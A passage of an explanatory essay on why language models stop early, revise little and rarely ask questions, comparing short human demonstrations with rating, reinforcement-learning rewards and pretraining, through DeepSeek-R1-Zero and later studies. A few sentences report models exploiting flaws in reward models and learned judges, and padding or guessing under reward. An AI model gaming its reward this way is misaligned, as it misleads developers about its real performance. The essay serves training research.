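# Long reasoning after reinforcement learning, and whether short human data explains one-shot answering

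## Why would short human data make a model answer in one go?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chatbot lets people exchange messages with such a model, while an agent also gives the model tools, such as a browser or a command line, and a task to carry out. Both often give a complete answer at the first attempt, without checking it, revising it or asking the user any questions. This one-shot answering combines three habits that may have separate causes: stopping early, revising little and seldom asking for missing information.

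*Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an American tourist who asks a web agent to plan a seven-day trip to Rome. The agent quickly returns a detailed itinerary without explaining why it included some sights and left out others. When the tourist asks follow-up questions, the agent misunderstands what the tourist wants, and the tourist gives up and does the research by hand. The example is hypothetical, but most users of these systems will recognise it. A human travel agent would probably have asked about budget and walking distance first, then checked the draft against opening hours before sharing it.

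The short-data explanation is that the three habits come from the people whom AI developers pay to write and rate training examples. On this account, those people spent only minutes on each example, so a model trained on their work behaves like someone who has only minutes to complete a task.

That account has looked less convincing since developers began to train models by reward on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, date this wave of training from OpenAI's model o1. Models trained this way write long reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and go back over their own steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so without first being trained to imitate demonstrations. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance's research group Seed, agents worked on single tasks for twelve hours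 at a stretch, and their average best score rose with the time they had. Whether such results refute the short-data explanation depends on what a model learns at each stage of its training.

### Where a model learns to stop

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains the model to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Many developers add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data that often includes worked reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues documents. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, since both follow questions on the web.

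In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects examples of good responses, called demonstrations, and trains the model to predict them token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. This is a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, yet after the full recipe, raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. A small amount of paid human work can evidently reshape how a model responds, and the short-data explanation requires at least that.

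SFT is also where a chat model typically learns to end its turn. A reply ends when the model emits a special token that marks the end. In a demonstration that marker comes right after the last word the person wrote, and the model learns to predict it exactly as it learns to predict any other token. For a prompt x and a demonstration y, training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every token of the demonstration and over the end marker. At the final position this pushes the probability of the marker up. At every earlier position some other token came next, so the marker's probability goes down. The trained model therefore has a stopping probability hₜ at each position t, and the chance that its reply runs past n tokens is

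(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

In the InstructGPT data, demonstrations for contractor-written prompts averaged 38 tokens. If a model trained to match that average had the same probability of stopping at every position, that probability would be 1/38, and the chance of a reply longer than 1,000 tokens would be below one in a hundred billion. A real model's stopping probability instead depends on what it has just written. It is close to zero in mid-sentence and high after a sentence that reads like a conclusion. So imitation teaches a model to stop when its text looks like a finished demonstration, which is a looser rule than stopping after 38 tokens. Under this rule, a model can keep going on a hard problem if it has some idea what a finished answer to a hard problem looks like.

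In preference tuning, people judge which of several responses is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine replies to the same prompt and had them rank the replies. They then trained a reward model, a second network that assigns each reply a score r(x, y), by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over pairs. Here y_w is the reply that the labeler preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model then trained the chat model by reinforcement learning: a prompt comes in, the model writes one reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode is over. From the score the procedure subtracts a penalty,

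β log [π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)],

which grows as a reply becomes less likely under the earlier SFT model than under the new one. The penalty exists to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. It has a side effect on length, though, since a reply that runs on past the point where the SFT model would almost surely have stopped is unlikely under the SFT model and therefore expensive. Preference tuning of this form starts from whatever stopping habit the demonstrations taught and charges the model for leaving it.

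Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic check. Barber and Denain describe a task as a prompt and a grader. For instance, the prompt might ask the model to fix a bug in a software repository, and the grader might be a set of tests that should pass once the bug is fixed. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever the successful ones did. Unless the developer adds a length penalty, a correct answer gets the same reward after fifty tokens of reasoning as after fifty thousand.

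However, common algorithms such as GRPO learn by comparing attempts at the same problem, so when all attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task. This kind of reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, and how often it does so depends on everything it learned before.

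### The explanation at its strongest

The short-data explanation has no standard statement. Different people have proposed parts of it, mostly while explaining something else, and its strongest version has to be pieced together from those parts.

The part about stopping has the best evidence. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of a stated length, up to 30,000 words, and found that none produced much more than 2,000. They suspected that the length of the SFT examples limited the length of the output. To test this, they trained three versions of a nine-billion-parameter base model using a set of 180,000 chat examples, from which they removed those longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The longest outputs came to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, even though all three models had been pretrained on far longer documents. A follow-up,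 *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024), puts outputs above 2,000 words at 0.1 percent of the chat data.

The introduction to *EdgeBench* argues that even where raw data about expert work exist, they leave out the trial and error, the reading of evidence and the response to feedback by which experts reached their results. ByteDance Seed uses this point to argue that agents must learn after deployment, but it also applies to human demonstrations. A demonstration is a finished text, without the crossed-out sentences, abandoned plans and rechecked arithmetic that went into it. Imitating finished texts trains a model to write as if no correction were needed, whether or not it can get things right the first time.

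The argument that human data explains why models rarely ask clarifying questions rests on how Ouyang and colleagues collected their data. Labelers had to do their best to infer what the customer who wrote a prompt wanted. They could not contact the customer, so a clarifying question would have gone unanswered. They marked about 5 percent of the SFT training prompts as ambiguous, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, which kept the worst cases out of the training set. The lack of clarifying questions therefore reflects which prompts were selected more than a preference for guessing. The guidelines for the final evaluations count asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is too confusing.

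The claim is that a model trained to imitate human demonstrations learns to stop where they stop, and paid demonstrations are short. The model also learns only from what people write down, and a person who has ten minutes writes down the answer and leaves out the doubts. In addition, the prompts were chosen because they could be answered as written. On this account, the model learns a lot about what finished work looks like but very little about how people produce it.

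This is a serious argument, but little of it depends on how long people spent writing. The model is trained only on the text they produced, and someone with a week to spare would probably produce a cleaner document, with even fewer traces of second thoughts. Length also depends on the task as well as on patience. The 38-token average in the InstructGPT data is partly due to prompts that contain several worked examples and call for one more, where the right continuation can be a single label however long the contractor thinks about it. Bai and colleagues made models write longer without any additional human writing. They had GPT-4o plan and write 6,000 long texts paragraph by paragraph, and adding these to the training data produced models that wrote more than 10,000 words.

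The explanation is therefore stronger without the appeal to time. The defensible part is that short, finished demonstrations, written by people who could not ask questions, teach a model to write short, finished replies without asking questions. Bai and colleagues have come close to showing this for the length of finished prose, but their experiment did not test whether a model checks its work or asks about a gap in the request.

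### How long paid people actually work on an example

The premise about minutes should still be checked separately, because people often repeat it without a source. Most published timings are for ratings. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items from each of two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A judgement took 56 to 57 seconds on average, excluding idle pauses. When the evaluators explained their reasoning aloud afterwards, it took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes.

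Annotators take longer to judge harder material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query took 419 seconds, about seven minutes. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked brought the time to 455 seconds, only 9 percent more. Thinking aloud, by contrast, increases the time fivefold, because annotators have to put their train of thought into words rather than just point to sentences they have already read carefully. Anyone buying thousands of judgements therefore has a clear motive not to ask for the reasoning behind them.

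The one good figure for demonstrations comes from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's early work on a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10. Contractors were paid by the hour, so they had no piece rate giving them a reason to hurry, and the comparison procedure had seven steps, including checking every claim against its reference. *WebGPT* describes this approach as going against the "conventional wisdom that human labelling tasks should be quick and repeatable", so the usual task in 2021 presumably took less than ten to fifteen minutes.

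WebGPT is also a partial counterexample to the claim that demonstrations hide the process. The contractors used an interface that recorded each search, click, scroll, quotation and return to the previous page, and the model learned to predict those commands. These quarter-hour demonstrations included searches that led nowhere, so they captured much of the contractors' trial and error, though not their thoughts.

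Ouyang and colleagues' tables give the number, source and length of their demonstrations, but not how long they took to produce. Demonstrations on customer prompts averaged 88 tokens, perhaps 65 words, so a rough guess is a minute or two of typing plus time to read the prompt and think. This is consistent with the premise but doesn't confirm it.

Developers now pay for human work that takes hours, though most of the published examples are tests, not training data. The tasks in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of models on professional work in 44 occupations, take an expert seven hours on average, and some take weeks. *EdgeBench* records an average of 57.2 hours of expert effort per task, with a maximum of 320. Neither benchmark shows a model imitating work of this length.

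Barber and Denain's evidence comes closest to current training data. It is drawn from interviews with 18 people in a market that they describe as largely hidden from view. Tasks for reinforcement learning usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and $20,000 is possible but rare. They don't report hours, but at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the usual price would buy two to twenty hours of someone's time, less whatever the vendor keeps. That time goes into writing the problem and a grader that recognises a solution, while the behaviour comes from the model's own attempts. Developers can also use the environments they buy to generate gold trajectories for SFT, which are human-verified runs that complete a task. One founder of a company that builds environments found it hard to say how much customers do this. Barber and Denain do not report how many hours of human work go into each gold trajectory.

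The premise that human data is short therefore holds for ratings, where published averages range from one to ten minutes. It is plausible for demonstrations, though the evidence is thin. It may well be out of date for the data used to train the newest agents, but the public figures are not enough to tell.

### Four causes that could produce the same habits

Even a true premise would leave open whether the demonstrations are to blame, because other parts of training push in the same direction.

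A rival explanation for one-shot answers is that raters judge single replies. In Ouyang and colleagues' procedure, raters score a clarifying question before the user could have answered it. They compare a question that hasn't yet helped the user with a complete answer that may be what the user wanted. Giving raters more time wouldn't change this. The remedy would be to judge the conversation a turn later, which researchers have tried. Single-reply rating may also discourage visible revision, since a reply that corrects itself halfway through looks worse than one that was right from the start. The effect on length is less clear. The guidelines warn against "overly long or rambling answers", but raters may also mistake a long answer for a thorough one.

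The tasks and rewards of later reinforcement learning could also explain one-shot answers. Training on problems that take many steps, with a grader that accepts only a correct result, rewards a model for checking its work, while training on short tasks, or with a grader that accepts half-finished work, rewards it for stopping. If the training environment has no user, the model cannot earn reward by asking a question. Barber and Denain report that most benchmark tasks involve a single turn. Their interviewees described growing interest in training with several turns between agent and user, which suggests that such training was not yet the norm. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that the field builds and measures agents by the quality of a one-shot final output, so the agents treat the first request as a full description of what the user needs. In their simulated travel-planning tests, extra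 effort from the user often brought little or no improvement over an agent working alone.

Pretraining text is the remaining candidate. Most published writing is a final draft, but the web also has forum threads where people notice their own mistakes, worked solutions that start again after a wrong turn, and support exchanges that open with a request for details. Later reward can strengthen these patterns if the base model has picked them up, though it has little to strengthen if they are very rare.

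The four candidates make different predictions for the three habits.

| Candidate cause | Stopping | Revising | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of demonstrations | Models stop near the lengths they imitated; longer demonstrations move that point | Rare until demonstrations contain corrections, whatever their length | Rare until demonstrations contain questions |
| Rating of single replies | Models stop once a reply looks complete to a rater | Visible corrections lose to polished text | Rare, because the score comes before the user's answer |
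| Later tasks and rewards | Models go on while extra work raises the reward, and stop early if the grader accepts partial work | Grows where a correction changes the checked result | Rare if tasks are fully specified or no user is present |
| Pretraining text | Little direct effect, since most documents have no turns to end | Base models that saw more corrections revise sooner under the same reward | Base models that saw more dialogue ask more after the same tuning |

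The most informative experiments change one of these factors and hold the others fixed. Bai and colleagues did this with the length of demonstrations, and the model's stopping point changed. A more precise test would compare long demonstrations without corrections to short ones with corrections. If the short ones produce more revision, then length was a proxy for content. To test single-reply rating, researchers could keep the demonstrations the same and have raters judge the answer that a model's question made possible, rather than the question itself. To test pretraining text, they could apply the same reward to different base models and see which begin to revise.

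The most often cited test is to remove the demonstrations altogether, but its results are easy to misread. If a developer applies reward directly to a base model and the model learns to reason at length, the result is compatible with the short-data explanation, because the model never saw the short demonstrations that are supposed to cause early stopping. A model that was trained on short demonstrations and then learned to reason at length under reward fits the explanation less well, because the habit turns out to be easy to overwrite. The worst fit would be a model that never saw demonstrations but still never asks for missing information, since short human examples cannot have taught it that.

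The habits may also change separately. If demonstrations caused all three, then training that overrides them should change all three together, at least roughly. If reward lengthens the reasoning and adds corrections but leaves questions as rare as before, then asking questions depends on something that the reward did not change.

All these comparisons are harder to make now because developers feed successful runs from reinforcement learning back into mid-training, as Barber and Denain report. A recent base model may therefore already have been trained on thousands of long traces in which another model checks and corrects itself. An experiment that starts from such a model still involves imitation, even if it skips the demonstrations. A clean test needs an older base model or one whose training text can be inspected.

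## What happened when models were trained by reward without long demonstrations?

The best-known experiment without demonstrations comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by zero-RL, that is, by applying RLVR directly to a base model without SFT. They argue that the answers people write for SFT often omit reflection and verification, so a model that imitates those answers may never find better ways to reason. This reason for leaving out SFT is close to the short-data explanation, but it does not appeal to time.

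### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to reason at length

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The text also included a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model had already been trained on many reasoning traces. R1-Zero therefore started without paid demonstrations, but its pretraining data included many examples of people working through problems.

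During training, Guo and colleagues put each problem in a short template that described a conversation between a user and an assistant. The assistant first thinks the problem through and then gives the answer, each inside its own pair of tags. The template therefore asked for reasoning before the answer, but not for long reasoning, checking or second attempts. They kept it bare so that they could observe what the model developed under reward.

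The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning inside the tags. To check results, a rule compared answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran code against test cases. There was no reward for length. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network as the judge because they had seen models exploit such judges in large training runs.

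For each problem the model made 16 attempts. The algorithm, GRPO, then gave attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r₁₆)) / std(r₁ … r₁₆),

which is how far its reward r lay above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely, including any "wait" and the marker that ends the reply, and makes the tokens of the wrong attempts less likely.

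At the start of training, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. On a problem with that success rate, about 93 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one correct answer, so the model already had successes to learn from.

As with InstructGPT, a penalty discouraged R1-Zero from moving away from a reference model. But this reference had never imitated short demonstrations, and DeepSeek replaced it every 400 steps with the latest version of R1-Zero. The penalty therefore slowed change without tying the model to when people stop writing.

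Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the model answered each problem repeatedly and submitted its most common answer. Responses grew steadily longer during training, as the model used hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore and improve its solutions.

The clearest evidence about length comes from step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Length and accuracy both jumped. Doubling the limit would have changed little if few attempts had come near it, so it was probably restricting the model by that point. The old limit was already hundreds of times the length of an average InstructGPT demonstration. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation, which is not quite right,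 because they also raised the limit.

Reflection seems to have increased too, though it is harder to measure. Guo and colleagues report that the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often during training, which they call an "aha moment". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs of reconsideration.

However, the example DeepSeek printed calls for caution because it doesn't include a correction. To solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x, R1-Zero squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and arrives at a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes "wait" three times, announces an aha moment and starts over, squaring both sides as before. The excerpt ends before anything different happens, though the restart may well have led to a correction. The rising accuracy is better evidence that the extra text was useful, but it doesn't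 show how much of the gain came from revision.

### DeepSeek-R1 did learn from demonstrations

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this in DeepSeek-R1, the better known of the two models, DeepSeek went back to the base model, trained it on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and only then trained it by reward.

DeepSeek next trained the model on about 800,000 more supervised examples, then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the examples were reasoning traces sampled from the model after the first round, with only the correct ones kept. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, about 60 times the length of InstructGPT's demonstrations on customer prompts. R1's long reasoning therefore isn't evidence of what a model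 does without long demonstrations.

The intermediate versions of R1 give some evidence of what demonstrations can do. After training on the first few thousand examples, the model scored 59.0 percent on AIME 2024, far above R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6 percent but well below the 77.9 percent R1-Zero reached. The first round of reward training then raised the model's score to 74.0 percent.

On IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, the ranking was reversed, with R1-Zero scoring 46.6 percent and the model just trained on the examples scoring 71.7 percent. Guo and colleagues attribute the latter model's lower mathematics score to the small number of examples. The comparison is loose because the versions had different amounts of reward training, but a few thousand demonstrations clearly changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

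### A larger run, and growth that did no good

Other groups soon tried to reproduce R1-Zero. Open projects such as Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo worked out which training settings keep these runs stable, but most studies used fairly small models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to two larger base models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. They began with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt and doubled it every 800 steps, up to about 64,000.

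The trillion-parameter model reached 89 percent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, and its responses grew steadily longer. The smaller model reached about 72 percent after 5,200 steps. Tang and colleagues also measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. Later training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

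The growth in length was partly due to the training objective. Because base models tend to write short responses, Tang and colleagues chose an objective that gives longer attempts more total weight. When they instead divided each attempt's contribution by its length, in a test on the 104-billion-parameter model, response length stayed constant throughout. Growth also depended on the algorithm. DAPO, an open variant of GRPO, lengthened responses faster than GRPO did, while another algorithm, GSPO, produced little growth.

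Responses sometimes grew longer with little or no benefit. Under a loose format rule, the smaller model gave its answer and then kept generating garbled text without stopping, while its reward stayed flat. Tang and colleagues solved this by rewarding only responses that ended properly after the answer. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally. Responses kept growing even on easy problems that the model already solved on the first attempt. Longer responses are therefore weak evidence of deeper reasoning unless accuracy also rises, and even then some of the extra text may be padding.

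To reduce the padding, Tang and colleagues collected the shortest correct traces, had the model trim them further, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. Their model was then learning from demonstrations too, though no person had written them. After more rounds of training by reward, it could answer at three levels of effort. On AIME 2026, it scored 68.8 percent with an average of 2,353 tokens, 90.8 percent with 8,085, and 91.4 percent with 20,817. At least on this test, most of the benefit of longer reasoning came within the first 8,000 tokens or so.

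Tang and colleagues also print examples of the trillion-parameter model checking its own work without a separate reward for doing so. In one, it calculates the volume of liquid in a partly filled tank, compares the result with a known formula, and then rechecks one of its integrals. They selected these examples and give no count of how often such checks occur or change an answer. The 104-billion-parameter model needed an additional, hand-designed reward before it began verifying its answers, so rewarding correct results alone doesn't produce this behaviour in every model.

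The trillion-parameter model also sometimes gave up too early. One problem asks how many triangles there are in a ten-by-ten grid with one diagonal drawn in. The model starts counting, calls the count complex, mentions the time it has already spent and guesses 20. The correct number is 110, one for each pair of a horizontal and a vertical line that don't meet on the diagonal. Tang and colleagues attribute such guesses to the reward, because an attempt that reaches the length limit gets no reward, whereas a guess in the right format may be correct. They used no human demonstrations at any stage, so short paid examples are unlikely to have caused this particular habit.

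### A run in which reasoning did not lengthen

Training by reward can also improve accuracy while responses stay short. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model specialised for mathematics. Following the set-up of an earlier replication by Zeng and colleagues, they used about 8,000 mathematics problems, a rule that checked the final answer and a limit of 4,096 tokens. They trained the model with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

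Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 77.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 13.3 to 23.3 percent on AIME 2024. Responses became shorter at first and then longer, but never longer than the base model's responses. Yeo and colleagues also counted five words that often accompany second thoughts: "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The base model already used "recheck" before training, and training did not make "recheck", "wait" or "alternatively" clearly more common.

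Yeo and colleagues suspect that the later rise in length came from the model drifting back towards the longer outputs it had started with, because the training procedure penalised it for moving away from them, and not from the beginning of longer reasoning. The KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, which measures how far apart their predictions are, fell as the responses got longer.

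| Run | Parameters | Token limit in training | AIME 2024 after zero-RL | Length of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 32,768, later 65,536 | 77.9% | Rose, with a jump when the limit doubled |
| Tang and colleagues, larger model | 1 trillion | About 4,000, rising to 64,000 | 89.1% | Rose steadily under an objective that favours length |
| Tang and colleagues, smaller model | 104 billion | About 4,000, rising to 64,000 | About 72% | Rose or stayed flat in tests, depending on the objective |
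| Yeo and colleagues | 7 billion | 4,096 | 23.3% | Fell, then recovered to no more than the base model's |

These runs differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Yeo and colleagues think model size was the main obstacle. The token limit may also have mattered, since it was an eighth of R1-Zero's first limit and left the model little room to try a second approach to a hard problem.

Yeo and colleagues also suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen too many short solutions to similar problems late in pretraining, and that this may have kept it from developing longer reasoning. They did not test this. If so, short examples did limit what reward could achieve, much as the short-data explanation predicts, but the examples came before SFT and need not have been written by people paid to do so.

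### Why the length of demonstrations is not a ceiling

R1-Zero learned to reason for thousands of tokens without any demonstrations. This rules out one version of the short-data explanation, that a model can reason only for as long as the demonstrations it imitated. Bai and colleagues found that a model's longest outputs tracked the longest examples in its training data. Their finding still holds for models whose training ends with imitation, but subsequent training by reward can raise that limit.

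Yeo and colleagues also saw reasoning grow longer in models that did have long demonstrations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning traces and then rewarded correct answers, with no bonus for length. Both models' reasoning grew until it reached the limit of 16,000 tokens, and accuracy then fell because too many attempts ran out of tokens before finishing. The length of demonstrations influences how long a model's reasoning is at first, but training with reward can make it much longer.

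R1-Zero shows that a model can learn long reasoning without paid demonstrations, but not whether short demonstrations hinder a model trained on them. Yeo and colleagues came close to testing this with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned one version on long traces and another on short ones, keeping only traces with correct answers, and then trained both with the same reward. With enough long traces, fine-tuning alone took the model above 70 percent on MATH-500, and training with the reward could add more than three points. The version with short traces levelled off below 55 percent, and the reward added almost nothing, even though it penalized short wrong answers more than long ones and so gave the model a direct incentive to think for longer when it was likely to fail.

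This is the best evidence here for the short-data explanation, since it suggests that short examples can leave a habit that later training by reward doesn't easily change. But other models wrote both sets of traces, so the result isn't evidence about how long paid people spend writing examples. The long traces came from a different model than the short ones and also contained corrections and changes of approach, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. It also compares the two versions' accuracy, which only indirectly indicates where each one stopped.

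In smaller models, training on good demonstrations can work better than reward alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.0 percent over four tests after zero-RL, 47.3 percent after imitating long traces, and 49.7 percent after imitation followed by reward. Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model scored 78.0 percent on AIME 2026 after fine-tuning on traces from their larger model, compared with 65.3 percent after zero-RL.

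All of these results concern problems with a known answer, mostly in mathematics. R1-Zero remained weak at writing and open-ended questions, for which it had received no reward. It also had no user to question during training, so it got no practice in asking for missing information.

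## Why does a reward for the final answer change where a model stops?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned the same reward for a correct answer whatever its length, yet its responses grew steadily longer during training. One possible reason is that a model that checks its answer and tries again will sometimes replace a wrong answer with a right one, and the reward then strengthens the habit of trying again. This kind of growth suggests that the model has learned to tell when its work is unfinished. But the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model can also treat long and short attempts differently. Responses may then lengthen without any benefit, and the growth shows only how the developer set up the training.

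### Stopping as a choice

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, treat reasoning as a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a candidate answer, then either stops or tries again. If it makes n attempts at a question, the probability of the whole run is

P(run) = [s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ] × [r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ₋₁] × (1 − rₙ).

Here sₖ is the probability of writing the k-th piece of reasoning with its answer, and rₖ is the probability of trying again after it. Zhao and colleagues divide the model's behaviour into a sampling policy, which produces answers, and a decision policy, which chooses between stopping and retrying. A single network does both, one token at a time, so the split is only a way of analysing the text. The run earns a reward of 1 if its last answer is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of any earlier answers.

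Suppose a model's first answer is right 40 percent of the time. It retries 70 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, only once each, and the retries are also right 40 percent of the time. Out of 100 problems, the model gets 40 right at first and keeps 36 of those answers. It retries the other 4 and 42 of the 60 wrong ones, and 40 percent of those 46 retries, or 18.4, are right. Its accuracy rises from 40 to 54.4 percent, although each attempt is still right only 40 percent of the time.

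In general, one retry adds

p(1 − p)(w − c)

to accuracy, where p is the chance that any one attempt is right, w is the share of wrong answers the model retries, and c is the share of right answers it retries. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. If w equals c, the model's suspicion is no better than chance and retrying gains nothing, however often it happens. The gain is also small on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

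Retries use tokens, and a developer may penalize the model for them. Of the 46 answers that the model retries, only 4 (8.7 percent) are right. Retrying raises that to 40 percent, an average gain of about 0.31 correct answers per retry. A penalty larger than 0.31 of the reward for a correct answer would outweigh that gain. Of the 54 answers that the model accepts at once, 36 are right, or two thirds, and retrying those would lower its accuracy even if there were no penalty. A reward for the final answer therefore encourages a longer response only when another attempt is more likely to be right than the answer the model already has.

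The accuracy formula that Zhao and colleagues use assumes unlimited retries, and gives 66.7 percent with the same numbers. A real model would probably gain less, because it has a token limit and its attempts aren't independent. If it misread the problem the first time, it may well misread it again.

A model gets practice in what to do after a wrong answer when it trains with a reward on its own attempts, but not when it trains on finished demonstrations. In the example, the model writes a wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

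### How the reward reaches each choice

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it multiplies the gradient from each answer and each decision by the same number. Zhao and colleagues call this balanced attribution.

In a small worked example, the question is 7 × 8. The model answers correctly about 60 percent of the time, stops after 90 percent of its right answers and retries after 80 percent of its wrong ones. In one run it answers 54, tries again, answers 56 and stops, which earns an advantage of +0.5. The update strengthens retrying after a wrong answer (a gradient of +0.099) and stopping after a right one (+0.050). However, it slightly weakens the model's ability to answer correctly (−0.099), because training makes both answers in the run more likely and has a larger effect on the wrong one, which was less likely to begin with.

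Runs that are right on the first attempt have the opposite effect, so this needn't do any harm over many runs. All the choices in a run share one score, which doesn't identify the choice that led to the right answer. The model can still learn when to retry because, over many runs, retrying after a wrong answer leads to more reward than stopping.

The penalty for moving away from a reference model, known as the KL penalty, has one term for each token. An attempt of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms, while a decision about whether to stop contributes only one if it takes a single token. Zhao and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore holds back changes in how a model solves problems much more than changes in when it stops, so reward training mainly improves when it stops. They see SFT as similar to a KL penalty with no reward to offset it, which they say explains why models fine-tuned on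 reflective text often reflect and then repeat their first answer.

This part of the theory is less convincing. A decision to retry leads to another attempt, so the penalty on that attempt's tokens also applies to the decision, as Zhao and colleagues' derivation shows. In the 7 × 8 case, where each answer has eight tokens, the penalty's effect on answering is only 2.4 times its effect on retrying. Real decisions also tend to take a phrase such as "let me recompute" rather than one token.

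The penalty is also weak or absent in many runs. Zhao and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) left it out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and responses still lengthened. So the penalty can't be what makes models reason for longer in general, though it may affect which habits change first.

### Retrying on multiplication problems

To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers. They trained one to imitate solutions that led straight to the answer, another to imitate solutions that could include failed attempts, checks and corrections, and a third with GRPO. They then tested all three on multiplying three-digit numbers by numbers of three to nine digits, with 100 problems of each size.

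| Training | 3 × 3 digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 74% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Imitating direct solutions | 75% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Imitating solutions with corrections | 96% | 94% | 49% | 4% | 0% |
| Reward for the right answer | 98% | 92% | 90% | 72% | 34% |

Training on direct solutions taught the model almost nothing. Training on solutions with corrections worked as well as training with reward on problems up to 3 × 5, so demonstrations can teach a great deal if they include corrections. On larger problems, performance dropped sharply for the model trained on corrections but declined slowly for the one trained with reward.

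Zhao and colleagues then looked for phrases such as "I made a mistake" to estimate how often each version retried. As the numbers in the problems grew, the reward-trained version's accuracy on first attempts fell from about 80 percent to below 20 percent. It still kept almost all of its right answers and retried 40 to 60 percent of its wrong ones, even on the hardest problems. The version that imitated corrections also kept its right answers, but it almost never retried a wrong one on the harder problems.

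They conclude that the reward-trained version did better on unfamiliar problems mainly because it made better decisions. For the largest numbers, their figures suggest that better first attempts mattered about as much. The imitating version solved none of the 100 problems, and since it rarely threw away a right answer, almost all of its first attempts must have been wrong. The reward-trained version solved 34 percent, a little under 20 percent at the first attempt and the rest by retrying.

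The experiment covers one model and one narrow skill, and Zhao and colleagues leave code and open-ended reasoning to future work. Still, it bears on the short-data explanation more directly than R1-Zero does, because this model had already been through SFT as a chat model. The reward then changed whatever stopping behavior it had learned from SFT.

### Why GRPO favours long failures

The usual GRPO objective, leaving out the KL penalty, is the average over problems of

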